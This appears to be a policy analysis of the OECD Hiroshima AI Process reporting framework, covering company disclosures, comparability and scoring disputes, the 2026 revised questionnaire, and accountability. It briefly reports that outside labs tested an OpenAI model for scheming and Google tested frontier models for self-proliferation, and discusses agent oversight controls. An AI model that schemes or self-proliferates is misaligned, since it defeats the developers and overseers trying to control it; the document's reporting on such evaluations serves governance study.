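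In question 3d, the OECD asks organisations whether they provide information about their training data sources "as appropriate", and Anthropic replied with a link. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) used a narrower question, with a list of ways to acquire data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* says in one sentence that Anthropic gets data by crawling the web, from its own products, through licences, from human annotators, and by generating it with models. The report supports this with a quotation from a document on Anthropic's own website, so the company was evidently willing to make these facts public. A more specific question from the OECD might have led Anthropic to include them in its OECD report.

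Hersey also says the reports vary widely partly because the form is unstructured, though each company still decides how much to write.

Commercial secrecy is a good explanation for some omissions, because the OECD publishes every answer in full. For example, a company has an obvious reason to be vague about how it protects model weights. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the lack of test results, since large developers publish many of them in system cards, and it cannot explain Anthropic's use of links, because the linked pages are public.

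Limited staff may explain the missing detail in the smallest firms' answers. Bogen and colleagues add that specialised suppliers often know little about the models they build on, because that information is spread among their clients and partners. Neither problem applies to Anthropic, which had already written the text and only needed to copy it into the form.

For the largest developers, the most likely explanation is that the OECD let them decide how much detail to give, and some saw little benefit in giving more. If so, better instructions should help. Bogen and her co-authors recommend that the OECD publish short examples of good answers, set minimum expectations for some questions, and add sub-questions where the answers have been vague. They also warn that asking for too much detail could discourage companies, especially small ones, from reporting.

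## Whether the reports can be compared, and the dispute over scoring them

When the OECD launched the framework, it promised "comparable information". For a comparison to mean much, two reports have to cover the same kind of thing (a whole company or a particular model), come from organisations in the same role, use words in the same sense, and date from about the same time. Otherwise, when two answers differ, a reader cannot tell whether the companies behave differently or only described different things.

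### Companies, models and roles

Bogen and colleagues sorted their 24 reports by scope and by role. Thirteen describe company-wide practices, ten combine company policy with material on particular models, and one is mainly about models. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the other ten mixed the two or took some other approach.

The study does not explain how the two groupings overlap, and its appendix gives each report's country, size and length but not its scope or role. Still, the totals imply that at most 38 of the 276 possible pairs among the 24 reports (about one in seven) consist of two company-wide reports that were both written mainly by developers or both by deployers. This maximum assumes that eight of the 13 company-wide reports came from developers and the other five from deployers. Readers can still compare parts of the mixed reports, but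 they have to find the matching parts themselves.

"Not applicable" answers also make the reports harder to score. Several organisations gave them to more than one question, and others wrote little about model training, research investment or technical safeguards because these fell outside their work. Counting a "not applicable" answer as zero would penalise a consultancy for not training models, but leaving it out of the average would let a developer raise its score by marking awkward questions that way.

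### The same words with different meanings

Ema and colleagues noticed that words such as "safety", "quality" and "transparency" often meant slightly different things to different organisations. They give no examples, but these are easy to find. Preferred Networks, a Japanese developer of language models, has "AI Quality Guidelines" that cover training data, privacy and whether users can recognise a product as AI. OpenAI, in its answer on metrics, uses "quality" to mean the quality of a model's outputs. Asked how else it shows transparency, Preferred Networks mentions its work on AI safety committees, which another company might call public policy work.

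The terms for risk levels are even harder to compare. OpenAI uses "Critical" for a model so capable that it needs sufficient safeguards before the company develops it further. TELUS Digital uses "Critical" for flaws in its computer infrastructure, and lists it after "Severe". It also rates a change request "High" risk if the request averages at least 3.5 on factors such as urgency and complexity. None of this is wrong, but a reader who searched the reports for "critical" risks would find two unrelated things.

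Filing dates are less of an obstacle to comparing the reports. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all filed within four days in April 2025, so timing cannot explain the differences between them. Amazon filed more than six months later, when both the technology and its rivals' practices could have changed. The "reporting period" in the OECD's table doesn't help much. The reports from NTT, TELUS and Preferred Networks are all dated 11 April 2025, but NTT's period is the first quarter of the year and the other two have the second quarter, which had only begun on 1 April. Anthropic's report is dated, but most of its answers are links to pages the company has since edited.

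### Two answers about testing

OpenAI and TELUS Digital both answered question 1c, about how they test whether a model or system is ready to leave development. OpenAI described how experts tried to make GPT-4o misbehave and how outside laboratories tested o1 for scheming and the ability to work alone.

TELUS Digital described ordinary software testing and did not name any AI model in its answer. A dedicated team runs ten kinds of test in an environment separate from the live one. These include unit tests of small pieces of code, regression tests to check that a change has not broken something that used to work, and stress tests to check how a system copes under heavy load. The company also checks the accuracy of a new system's results by running it in parallel with the old one.

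Both answers are reasonable. OpenAI tests whether a model could do harm if misused or act against its developer's wishes, while TELUS Digital tests whether its software works and keeps data safe. TELUS Digital also states that a system must meet acceptance criteria before it goes live, a rule missing from OpenAI's answer, but it doesn't give the criteria. A scorer who counted kinds of test would rank TELUS Digital first, and one who looked for named outside testers would rank OpenAI first, but neither ranking would show a customer which company is more careful.

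Google's answer covers both tests of frontier models for hacking and self-proliferation, which readers could compare with OpenAI's, and pre-launch tests of applications, which they could compare with TELUS Digital's. To give the whole answer a single score, they would have to decide how much each kind of testing should count.

Narrow factual questions produce answers that are much easier to compare. In 1e, the OECD asks whether organisations reward people who report flaws. Google and OpenAI describe programmes that do, Preferred Networks writes that it has none, and TELUS Digital says it concentrates on reporting channels "rather than providing external incentives". Readers can easily compare these four answers even though the organisations differ in size and role. The reports can therefore support comparisons on particular points, but they are a poor basis for an overall ranking.

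### The sample ranking in Tokyo

At their Tokyo meeting on 3 June 2025, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi presented evaluation criteria and a sample ranking. Several participants "strongly objected", according to the researchers' article for the OECD's website. Their paper on the meeting includes neither the criteria nor the ranking, so outsiders cannot judge whether participants objected to scoring in general or to this particular scheme.

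Eight days later, Ema and colleagues sided with the objectors in a presentation to an OECD workshop, asking auditors, rating agencies, consultants and the media not to rank companies without considering differences in their business models. They repeated the point in July at an event in Vancouver for government AI safety institutes. *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) attributes this view to "many companies". The objection does not rule out a ranking that takes business models into account, and both presentations list better comparability among the shared goals.

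One objection is that scores punish candour. Some participants wanted a culture in which no organisation suffers for taking part, and Preferred Networks' report shows why they might worry. Its whole answer to 1c is that it is "considering" red teaming for its language-model products. It has no reward programme for reporting flaws, and it does not disclose test results unless a contract requires it. A simple checklist would give the company three zeros, and would give full marks to a firm that claimed to do all three without offering any evidence. Preferred Networks would then know what to write next year. (Its report is not a perfect example of candour, because elsewhere it says that it conducts red teaming "as necessary". Two careful scorers could give it different marks.)

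Ema and colleagues also warn that simple scores could discourage companies from reporting. A company with a low score might look worse than one that never took part. Meta, for example, filed no report, so it would have no score.

Scores can also leave out context, such as the differences in industry structure and culture that the researchers mention. The reports also show many differences in business model. Preferred Networks, for example, gives technical documents to particular customers when it delivers their systems. A scorer who counted only public documents would miss these, although the customers may be better informed than the users of a consumer chatbot.

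The final objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The number of tests a company describes may be a fair sign of how much testing it does, as long as nobody gets credit for the number. If a rating agency awards points for it, companies will describe more tests, because adding a paragraph takes much less effort than hiring a testing team. Ema and colleagues fear that companies would then work only on their scores and that transparency would suffer.

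Parts of TELUS Digital's 43-page report show that a long answer can prove little. In one answer, the company writes that it "appears to have a comprehensive approach" to risk, as though describing another company. The drafter was probably summarising company documents, perhaps with software, rather than reporting first-hand knowledge. A score that rewarded coverage would rate such an answer highly.

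### The case for comparison

Bogen and colleagues worry more about reports that readers cannot compare, because good practice then does little for a company's reputation. At first, when few companies take part, participation can itself be a useful signal. Later, the scheme's value depends on whether readers can tell the best companies from those with a lot to improve.

They add that companies may resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices. A vague format helps companies with such gaps because their reports can pass for good ones. Customers lose out, because a business choosing between two AI suppliers will probably rely on price and brand if the reports don't help it compare them.

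This argument gives some reason to be cautious about the objections raised in Tokyo. Many of the participants worked for companies that had filed reports, and Ema and colleagues do not list any customers' representatives or investors as attending. The objectors may still be right, but the meeting was a poor test of whether the people who would use a ranking wanted one.

The objection about context has the best evidence, since few pairs of reports share both a scope and a role. Scoring could plausibly discourage companies from reporting voluntarily, but this is untested, and Ema and colleagues give no example of a company that left a reporting scheme because of a low score. Whether candid companies score worse depends on the scoring method. A scorer could give more credit for a plain "not yet implemented" than for a vague claim, and the researchers say that readers value such admissions.

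Goodhart's law is a serious problem for measures such as length or the number of policies, but it does less harm when a score measures what readers want. A company that wanted points for naming its outside testers would have to name them, and the testers could then contradict a false account. The same is true of publishing error rates, although a company might choose easy tests.

### How outsiders scored safety frameworks

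In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded another kind of document, the frameworks in which 12 large developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They did the work at SaferAI, which had advised the OECD on its questionnaire.

The assessment used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. On each criterion, a company could score from 0%, if its framework did not mention the subject, to 100%. A firm commitment earned more than a phrase like "we may consider". Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion would have scored 54%.

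Stelling and colleagues could compare one kind of document on one subject because the companies had a similar role and had all promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish a framework. An earlier SaferAI rating had covered everything the companies published. Stelling and colleagues dropped that approach partly because some companies publish far more than others, which could favour the larger ones. They also had an outside standard to score against, which earlier researchers had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a quotation and their reasons for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact passage.

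Even under these conditions, the ranking depends on what the scorer counts. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their focus on written commitments, since other ratings include things like safety research and model cards. Written commitments can also mislead. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. The researchers disclose another weakness, that SaferAI helped write the framework of the third-ranked company, G42.

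Five of the 12 companies also filed an OECD report in 2025. The table shows their framework scores beside the length of those reports.

| Company | Framework score, from Stelling and colleagues | Length of OECD report, from Bogen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 10 pages |
| OpenAI | 33% | 30 pages |
| Google (framework by Google DeepMind) | 20% | 28 pages |
| Microsoft | 18% | 60 pages |
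| Amazon | 18% | 23 pages |

Of the five companies, Anthropic has the best framework score and the shortest OECD report, while Microsoft has the longest report and ties for the lowest score. Ranking the companies by report length would give a very different order from ranking them by score, though five companies are too few to prove a pattern.

A similar exercise with the OECD reports might work for these five companies on a few well-chosen questions. The scorers would first have to decide whether to count information on linked pages, and that decision alone could move Anthropic from one end of the ranking to the other.

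### Proposals to make the reports comparable

The most useful proposal is probably to separate the questions by role. Microsoft suggested modules for model developers, application developers and deployers that companies could combine. The handbook by Ema and colleagues, which includes Microsoft's suggestion, also proposes either separate templates or a common core with optional sections. Bogen and colleagues want the OECD to specify which questions apply to whom, and suggest a "HAIP-lite" for organisations that would struggle with the full form. Version 2.0 now sorts questions by role.

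Role tracks would remove many "not applicable" answers but would not settle whether an answer is about one model or the whole company. The handbook therefore asks organisations to state this at the start, along with their role and intended audience. Ema and colleagues decided against a different questionnaire for each audience because it would make the scheme less flexible and less coherent. Bogen and colleagues instead suggest layered reports, with a plain summary for general readers and technical annexes for experts.

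The handbook comes with a worksheet that gives two sample answers to each question, one common and one more detailed, which Ema and colleagues generalised from the April 2025 reports. They also advise companies to mark measures as implemented, in progress or not yet implemented. These labels would make answers much easier to compare, and they protect candour better than a general appeal not to rank anyone. The sample answers will help a small firm that doesn't know where to start, but if many firms copy them, reports will look alike while practices differ.

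Ema and colleagues proposed a shared glossary, based on definitions from the OECD and others, to deal with differences in vocabulary. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for Japanese organisations, now includes a glossary of terms such as red teaming and guardrails. It defines a red team as an authorised group that imitates attackers to test an organisation's security. This fits some of the work Google describes, but OpenAI's red teamers also look for unwanted behaviour unrelated to security. A glossary will help only if companies use its definitions or say where they depart from them.

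Requiring minimum content would do more to make the reports comparable. Bogen and colleagues recommend minimum expectations for some questions, more figures, and a mix of structured and open questions. They also want companies to state whether anyone has independently audited parts of the report and, if so, who did it, when, and what they found. A list of required facts is easy to turn into a scorecard, which may concern companies that dislike scoring. But such a scorecard would at least show readers which facts were missing, without being presented as a measure of how safe a company is.

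Better search tools would be the easiest improvement, since they require nothing from the companies. Bogen and colleagues asked for filters by role, size and topic, and the handbook proposes a way to search individual answers. The OECD's current page offers a search by keyword, country and reporting period, so a reader who wants to compare only developers still has to know which organisations they are.

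## The 2026 version of the questionnaire and its first reports

The OECD adopted several of these proposals in Version 2.0. In March 2026, its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* page carried a notice that a streamlined version was coming and that organisations could join a pilot. Organisations from seven countries took part. The OECD launched the finished form in Paris on 28 May, alongside a meeting of digital ministers under the French G7 presidency. It wanted the form to be manageable for small companies and to suit organisations that use AI without building it.

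### How the new form works

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the seven sections of the first version. It has 31 numbered questions instead of 39, but these have 43 lettered follow-ups, so the form is not really shorter. It is probably quicker to fill in, because many questions are answered by ticking boxes.

A respondent first declares whether it is a model developer, an application developer, a deployer or something else, and it can choose more than one. Symbols beside each question show which roles the question suits, though these are only recommendations. The OECD recommends 30 of the 31 questions to model developers, 30 to application developers and 22 to deployers. A small firm that builds an app on another company's model therefore faces nearly the same list as Google, while a hospital that uses someone else's chatbot can skip the questions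 on copyright and bug bounties.

Most questions begin with tick boxes or a choice of "yes", "no" and "not applicable", followed by a text box. For example, insider threats, previously the last part of question 2g, now have their own question, 11D. It has boxes for vetting staff, watching for unauthorised access, training, and procedures for raising the alarm, and another for companies that leave all of this to a supplier. A reader can now count the companies that say they monitor for insider threats without interpreting dozens of paragraphs. In 11E, respondents describe their main security measures in their own words.

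Some questions have only boxes to tick, with no request for a description, including those on copyright (9A and 9B), handling vulnerabilities (12), monitoring after release (13) and controls for AI agents (14A). Under question 11, on security, a company may skip the first four sets of boxes and describe its overall approach under "Other", which a count of ticked boxes would miss.

Nearly every question also has a field for the tools or metrics the organisation uses, linked to an online OECD catalogue. The field restores the pilot draft's request to name metrics but has no place for the scores.

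### Thresholds for "unreasonable" risk

The first version mentioned "unreasonable risks" only as an example in its opening question. In 1A of Version 2.0, the OECD asks how the organisation sets the thresholds at which a severe risk may count as unreasonable unless it is reduced. A footnote describes thresholds based on capability, as in the commitments developers made in Seoul in 2024, and thresholds based on harm, judged by its impact, scale and reversibility.

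An organisation without formal thresholds may describe its policies or decision processes instead. This option is sensible for a company that makes legal research software, but a developer of frontier models could also use it. The most informative parts of 1A are also optional. A company "may" give examples of situations in which its systems could pose an intolerable risk, and "may" explain how its safeguards increase with a model's capabilities.

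The tick boxes in question 1 partly fix the first version's worst omission, its failure to mention weapons of mass destruction or hacking with AI. One box is for organisations that have set capability thresholds, and its examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and dangerous autonomy. If a frontier developer leaves this box empty, that is informative, because it was prompted directly. But the one box covers all these dangers, so a company with a threshold for hacking and none for biological weapons would tick the same box as a company with both.

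### Who decides, and on what evidence

Question 2A is probably the best addition. In answering it, respondents describe who may deploy a model or system, what evidence and criteria that person or body needs, who has to sign off, and what safeguards must be in place first. The question also covers how to interpret the results of risk evaluations, including their limitations.

Question 21 has a box for oversight by the board of directors, and in 21A the organisation explains which bodies decide, which only advise, and who is ultimately accountable. The OECD has thus met two requests from Bogen and colleagues, who wanted reports to cover decisions in high-risk situations and the role of the board. It still does not ask whether safety teams are independent of product teams.

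A company could still answer questions 2A and 21A without explaining what happens when a safety body objects to a launch. OpenAI and Google did not explain this in 2025. But a reader who learns that the head of the product division makes the final decision will have a fair idea of how such a dispute would end.

### AI agents and national safety institutes

The first version had no question about AI agents. Question 14 of Version 2.0 covers whether the organisation develops or deploys them, and 14A covers the controls it applies, such as limits on the tools an agent can use, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring, and logs of what the agent did. One of the choices in 14A is "Not currently implemented", and very few other questions have a similar option.

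Question 2 also has boxes for methods of finding risks in agents and for assessing what happens when several agents interact. Question 13 has a box for emergency controls, such as interrupting an agent halfway through a series of actions or withdrawing its permissions. In question 26, a company can tick a box to say that it tells users when a system is acting on their behalf, such as when it buys something or sends a message.

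Together these cover the main kinds of safeguard. The OECD does not ask how often staff have had to stop an agent or whether an agent has ever exceeded its permissions, and the answers would show whether the controls work.

National AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced models, and several cooperate in an international network. Question 2 covers their involvement twice, once as a follow-up for organisations that tick independent red teaming and once as a separate yes/no question. A "yes" is easier to check than most answers because an institute could contradict it. But the company does not have to name the institute or the model, or report what the institute found. OpenAI named the American and British institutes in 2025 without being asked, so a bare "yes" from it would disclose less than it did then.

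Two further additions come from the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, another set of voluntary promises. One is a box about testing models in under-represented languages. The other is question 20, on whether the organisation publishes statistics about how people use its AI in different occupations and regions.

### The old question on testing and its replacement

Question 1c, on testing before release, has become two questions:

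| | First version: 1c | Version 2.0: 2 and 2A |
|---|---|---|
| What the organisation provides | A description of how it tests "fitness for moving beyond the development stage" | Ticks for the kinds of testing it does, then a brief account of how it decides to deploy |
| What it can avoid | Who decides, by what criteria, and who signs off | How any test works, and who the outside testers are |
| What it can avoid in both | The model tested, the results, and whether a bad result ever stopped a release | The same |

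The replacement would have improved some of the 2025 answers and made others worse. TELUS Digital wrote that a system must meet acceptance criteria before it goes live but did not give the criteria, which 2A explicitly asks for. Google wrote that its test results help "inform launch decisions", and under 2A it would also have to say who makes those decisions.

OpenAI's answer would probably be less detailed under Version 2.0. The company could accurately tick "Independent third-party red teaming" and add nothing more, which would tell readers less than before. The OECD no longer asks anyone to describe how they test, which is a real loss for the most advanced developers, though OpenAI could still put the details under 2A as part of the evidence for its decisions.

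### How far the revision corrects the faults of 2025

The revision helps with the most common fault, vagueness. The six old questions that invited a bare "Yes" now all have follow-ups. For example, a company that uses technical standards can now tick them on a list. On training data, the OECD has changed "does your organization provide information" to "how", but the checkboxes are for ways of providing it, such as public documents or reports to regulators. A company can therefore complete the question without naming any data source, though it must link to whatever it has published.

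The role declaration partly clarifies the scope of a report. However, a company can declare three roles at once without saying which of them an answer is about, and the form doesn't separate company-wide policy from practice on a single model. Some questions also have a very loose scope. Question 15A, for example, covers what a company publishes "for any of your AI products", so a developer with ten models can tick the box if it publishes red-teaming results for one of them.

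Companies can still answer with links, which is enough for some questions, such as those on privacy policies and reward programmes. The tick boxes partly address the problem with Anthropic's 2025 report, in which most answers linked to pages that the company later edited, because a tick stays in the report even if the website changes. In the text boxes, though, a company can still write only "please see our Transparency Hub", and it does not have to supply a dated copy of the page.

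The form's treatment of figures has barely changed. It has no place for error rates, test scores or incident counts. The closest thing to a request for a number is an optional question about the staff time and money an organisation spends on compliance, which would mostly help the OECD judge how burdensome compliance is.

The revision also does little to separate existing measures from planned ones. Apart from "Not currently implemented" in 14A, the clearest prompt is in 26A, where organisations can explain that a way of informing users is still planned or in testing. The revision could easily have included the three labels from the handbook by Ema and colleagues in each list of checkboxes.

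Nor has outside checking improved. Version 2.0 lacks the question about independent audits that Bogen and colleagues wanted, and the OECD still verifies nothing.

A few changes make the questionnaire weaker. In the first version, question 6d was about research to minimise the socio-economic and environmental risks of AI. Question 29, which replaces it, is about "considerations", with productivity and the adoption of AI among the examples, so a company could answer it with a study of how much time its product saves. The words "bias" and "disinformation" no longer appear, although "fairness" and "information integrity" cover some of the same ground.

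The copyright safeguards that a company can tick under 9A include preparing data in a "transformative" way and training that makes "non-consumptive use" of it. These phrases are part of the argument that training on protected works is lawful without permission. A company that ticks them is stating its legal position, which a musician whose songs are in the training data would probably not consider a safeguard.

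### The criticism that firms need not name their risks

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) studied what large companies say in public about AI risks. It compared 539 documents from 200 of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies with a list of 24 risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of these risks. Developers of general-purpose AI mentioned discrimination (85%) more often than misalignment (15%), meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed.

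They consider Version 2.0 an improvement, mainly because of its structured questions, its attention to roles and its coverage of agents. But they object that the OECD does not ask organisations which AI risks they face, or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could describe its whole risk management process without naming one risk it faces. They had found the same gap in companies' own documents, where 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some safeguards but rarely connected them to a particular risk.

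The wording of the form mostly supports them. In question 7, an organisation fills in a table of its tools and practices, with rows for stages in a system's life, such as "Plan and design" and "Deploy". A company could write "red teaming" beside one stage and "monitoring" beside another, and a reader would not know what the company was looking for in either. The criticism is less fair to the questions on privacy, copyright and cybersecurity, because the answers there relate to a named problem. The form also invites examples of intolerable risks in 1A, but that part is optional, and companies with especially worrying examples have less reason than others to supply them.

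Saeri and colleagues argue that listing risks need not expose a company's weak points, because a company can acknowledge a risk without describing its defences. They compare this to the requirement that American listed companies publicly describe how they manage cybersecurity risk. A long list of risks might also burden small firms and bring back the "not applicable" answers that the OECD was trying to reduce. The proposal from Saeri and colleagues allows for this by having every large company report on a short common list, and then on further risks that depend on its industry and its role in AI.

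The OECD could address much of the objection by organizing the table in question 7 by risk instead of by stage. A bank would then have to fill in the row for "fraud", and a model developer the row for "biological weapons", even if only to say it had done nothing yet.

### Who has filed under Version 2.0

Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, according to the OECD's 23 November post *Inside AI risk management*. The OECD's table lists 2 October as the publication date for all 31. Four more organisations, none of them a well-known developer, followed in November.

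At the launch in May, the OECD named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the new form. Thirty-one organisations had filed by the end of November, but only about 20 of them were on the May list. Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank, Capgemini and Zalando were among those that had pledged but not filed, while Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi filed without being on the list.

Pledges were much more reliable in 2025, when 12 of 13 companies kept theirs within about ten weeks. The 2026 list is longer and includes many small French start-ups. Some of them probably signed up for the launch in Paris without a clear idea of the work involved.

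The OECD originally wanted reports by 1 September 2026 for its next analysis, and its overview page continued to show that date. The November post gives 15 January 2027 instead. This gives late companies another four and a half months and makes the figures published so far provisional.

Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 filed again, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Salesforce, another of the 16, says in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that it sees the framework as a way to reduce the fragmentation of AI governance. Nine organisations did not file again, although five of them (ABEJA, Amazon, KYP.ai, Preferred Networks and SoftBank) had pledged in May that they would.

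The other 15 of the 31 were new. Nine came from France, which had no reports in 2025. They include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and the legal research company Jus Mundi. The French reports, together with the large Japanese turnout the year before, suggest that a government can greatly affect who takes part by promoting the scheme at home. For readers interested in advanced models, the most important newcomer is Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models.

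It is not yet clear whether the four large American developers gave more specific answers than in 2025. The OECD's first figures are totals for all the organisations, so they cannot show whether one company's text improved. The new form itself makes some difference, especially for Anthropic, because a company cannot answer a list of tick boxes with a link. Readers could judge better from the text boxes, by checking whether Anthropic wrote out its answer to 2A, whether Google named anyone who can stop a launch, and whether OpenAI still identified its outside testers.

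### What the first reports show about AI agents

The OECD followed its November post with a second, *Governing agentic AI* (2026), on 1 December. It reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Some have only a handful of agents for internal research, and at least one has agent features across thousands of product releases. The uses include customer service, healthcare and online marketplaces.

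| Finding | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Build or deploy AI agents | 26 of 31 |
| Report specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 of 26 |
| Describe how agents fit into their risk management across a system's life | 16 of 26 |
| Describe assessing the whole system around the model | 8 of 26 |

The last row matters most because a model that is harmless in a chat window can do damage once it has access to a company's email and payment systems, so testing the model alone misses much of the risk. The eight organisations also look at the tools, data and memory the agent can use, the other systems it connects to, and the work it supports. Their methods include threat modelling (working out in advance how an attack or failure could happen) and reviews of the system's design.

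Size does not seem to be decisive. One of the organisations, with fewer than ten employees, examines each AI tool for "what it could do without human action", which is a useful question that takes little effort to ask.

The numbers fall as the answers require more effort. The wording of the second row closely matches a box in question 2, so most of the 20 probably only had to tick it and add a few words. The third and fourth rows depend on what organisations wrote. Some of the other 18 may look beyond the model and assess the whole system without having mentioned it, since the form has no question about this. Still, the second row alone would make agent risks seem much better managed than the fourth row suggests.

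### Whether a tick measures practice

Ticked boxes and written answers are both claims that the organisation attests to, but written answers reveal more. In 2025, the text around Fayston Preparatory School's "Yes" answers made it obvious that the school had only a plan. If the school ticked the same measures in its 2026 report, those ticks would count the same as Google's in any total. The report's text boxes might still show that the measures were only planned, but the totals would not.

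Checkbox lists also suggest the right answers. Question 8 lists 15 security measures for testing, from isolated test environments to limits on internet access. The list may remind an honest company of a measure it uses but forgot to mention, which makes its report more complete. But a less careful company can tick all 15 in under a minute, whereas a blank text box would at least have required it to know that such measures exist.

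Some ticked boxes are more informative than others. A paid bug bounty is easy to verify because outsiders must be able to find the programme to claim rewards, and the company gives details or a link in 4A. A claim to "regularly review security measures" is almost impossible to disprove. Some boxes contain phrases like "where feasible" or "as appropriate", which let a company tick them after doing very little.

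Still, an empty box is more informative than an omission in the written answers of 2025. Six of the 26 organisations with agents did not report any specific way of identifying the risks, even though the form offered a box for it. In the first version, a company that said nothing about agents might simply not have thought to mention them. A company may tick too many boxes, but it has no reason to leave out a safeguard it has. The OECD's totals are therefore best read as upper limits. At most 20 of the 26 have a specific method for identifying the risks of their agents, and the true number may well be lower.

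## Whether reporting makes companies accountable

Whether the scheme makes an organisation accountable depends on what happens if it ticks a box for a safeguard it does not have, or describes a careful process for handling incidents and then handles one badly. In a widely used definition, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens's 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

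Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency. Published information can help a forum hold an organisation to account, but publishing it only counts as accountability if a particular body examines it. His definition does allow an organisation to impose the obligation on itself, for example by volunteering for an audit, and the consequences can be as informal as bad publicity. So the reporting framework doesn't fail his test just because it is voluntary.

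### The scheme against Bovens's definition

Filing is voluntary. Meta helped draft the questions but has never answered them, and the OECD cannot penalise it for that. An organisation that does file takes on something closer to an obligation, because it attests to its answers and is expected under the rules to file a new report every 12 months. But it can let its report lapse, as nine organisations have, and still be listed in the OECD's table.

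The reporting framework has no clear forum in Bovens's sense. The OECD receives the reports but declines to assess them. Anyone can read them, but the public is too loose a body to count as a forum, since nobody in it has the job of reading them. The closest thing to an official verdict came in September 2025, when the OECD (2025) announced that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The announcement praised the developers as a group and relied on their own descriptions. A forum in Bovens's sense could also say which company had done too little.

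Under its rules, the OECD can request an extra submission between yearly reports, and an organisation that doesn't respond in time can lose its listing under the HAIP brand. The OECD could use this power to ask a particular company follow-up questions, but there is no public sign that it has ever done so. Other readers can also write to a company, but they can't penalise it for not replying.

The OECD can also remove an organisation for inaccurate information or for conduct inconsistent with its report. But the rules do not name anyone to investigate, and they include no procedure for outsiders to complain or for the company to defend itself. OECD staff do not assess the answers, so they are unlikely to discover a false one on their own.

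A company that gives a false answer could face legal action outside the scheme. For decades, the US Federal Trade Commission has treated false statements in companies' privacy policies as deceptive, even when no law required the company to write one. It could in principle treat false statements in an OECD report the same way, and investors could sue over a false statement that affected a share price. A company is well protected against both kinds of action if its answers are vague.

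Under the framework, companies voluntarily take on a duty to explain, the forum could ask questions but declines to judge, and there is one mild sanction. This falls well short of accountability as Bovens defines it, but it offers more than a company's own website because the answers are dated and attested, and they respond to questions that the company did not choose alone.

### Who reads the reports, and what they do with them

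A weak official forum would matter less if customers, investors or regulators used the reports to reward and punish companies. They would first have to know about the reports, and about half of the respondents to the survey by Bogen and colleagues had only a general idea of the framework. The researchers think awareness is a particular problem among deployers, who either consider the scheme irrelevant to them or do not know that it could help them choose a supplier.

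Deployers have the most obvious use for the reports, and Ema and colleagues found that some companies wrote with these customers in mind. Bogen and her co-authors describe how a report could help a customer compare how suppliers test for safety and handle incidents. Neither study names a customer that chose or rejected a supplier because of a report.

The evidence on investors is more direct. In October 2026, 20 months after the framework opened, four specialists in AI and investment wrote in *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*, a post on the OECD's blog, that investors worldwide still lack a common disclosure framework or comparable indicators for judging whether an AI company is trustworthy. As a result, they wrote, investors often discuss trustworthiness but rarely assess it. These were their own views, not the OECD's. Still, if the Hiroshima reports were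 serving investors well, one would expect to read about it on the OECD's own blog.

There is no known public example of a regulator opening an inquiry or changing a decision because of a report. This is only weak evidence that reports never influence regulators or buyers, because regulators do much of their reading in private and buyers rarely publish their reasons for choosing a supplier.

Researchers and the companies themselves clearly read the reports. Researchers' criticism helped to shape Version 2.0. Some of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed had read other companies' answers and commented on how much the level of detail varied. A company that sees a rival naming its outside testers may feel some pressure to do the same, but nobody has yet shown that this has happened.

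### Effects that companies report about themselves

Most of the claimed benefits are internal. Ema and her co-authors heard that reporting improved contact between departments, and Bogen and colleagues say it can also help a company find gaps and bring scattered policies together. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications cites such feedback as evidence that the framework builds capacity inside organisations as well as informing the public.

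This is plausible, since a large company that answers 39 questions about itself is likely to find that two departments gave different answers to the same question. But all of the evidence comes from the organisations that filed, and much of it from the people who wrote the reports, who have some reason to believe that the work was worthwhile. Neither study describes an outsider, such as an auditor or a customer, noticing that a company had become more careful, or names a safeguard that a company added to avoid leaving an answer blank.

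Better evidence would not be hard to collect. A researcher could compare the published policies of companies that filed reports with those of similar companies that did not, before and after the filings. Bogen and her co-authors suggest a simpler approach, in which companies state in their reports how their governance has changed, whether because of the framework or for other reasons. These statements would still be self-reports, but an employee or a journalist could more easily contradict a specific claim, such as "we created an escalation path in March", than a vague one.

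Bovens counts learning as one of the purposes of accountability, but he thinks it comes partly from knowing that an outsider will ask awkward questions. A company that tidies up its policies while filling in a form does some of this learning without facing the questions.

### The case for a voluntary scheme

The best argument for the voluntary design is that the OECD can't pass laws or fine anyone, so the realistic alternative is no common form at all, at least across this many countries. By the end of November 2026, 44 organisations from 11 countries had filed at least once. They included companies from countries with no binding AI law and small firms that a law on frontier models would never cover.

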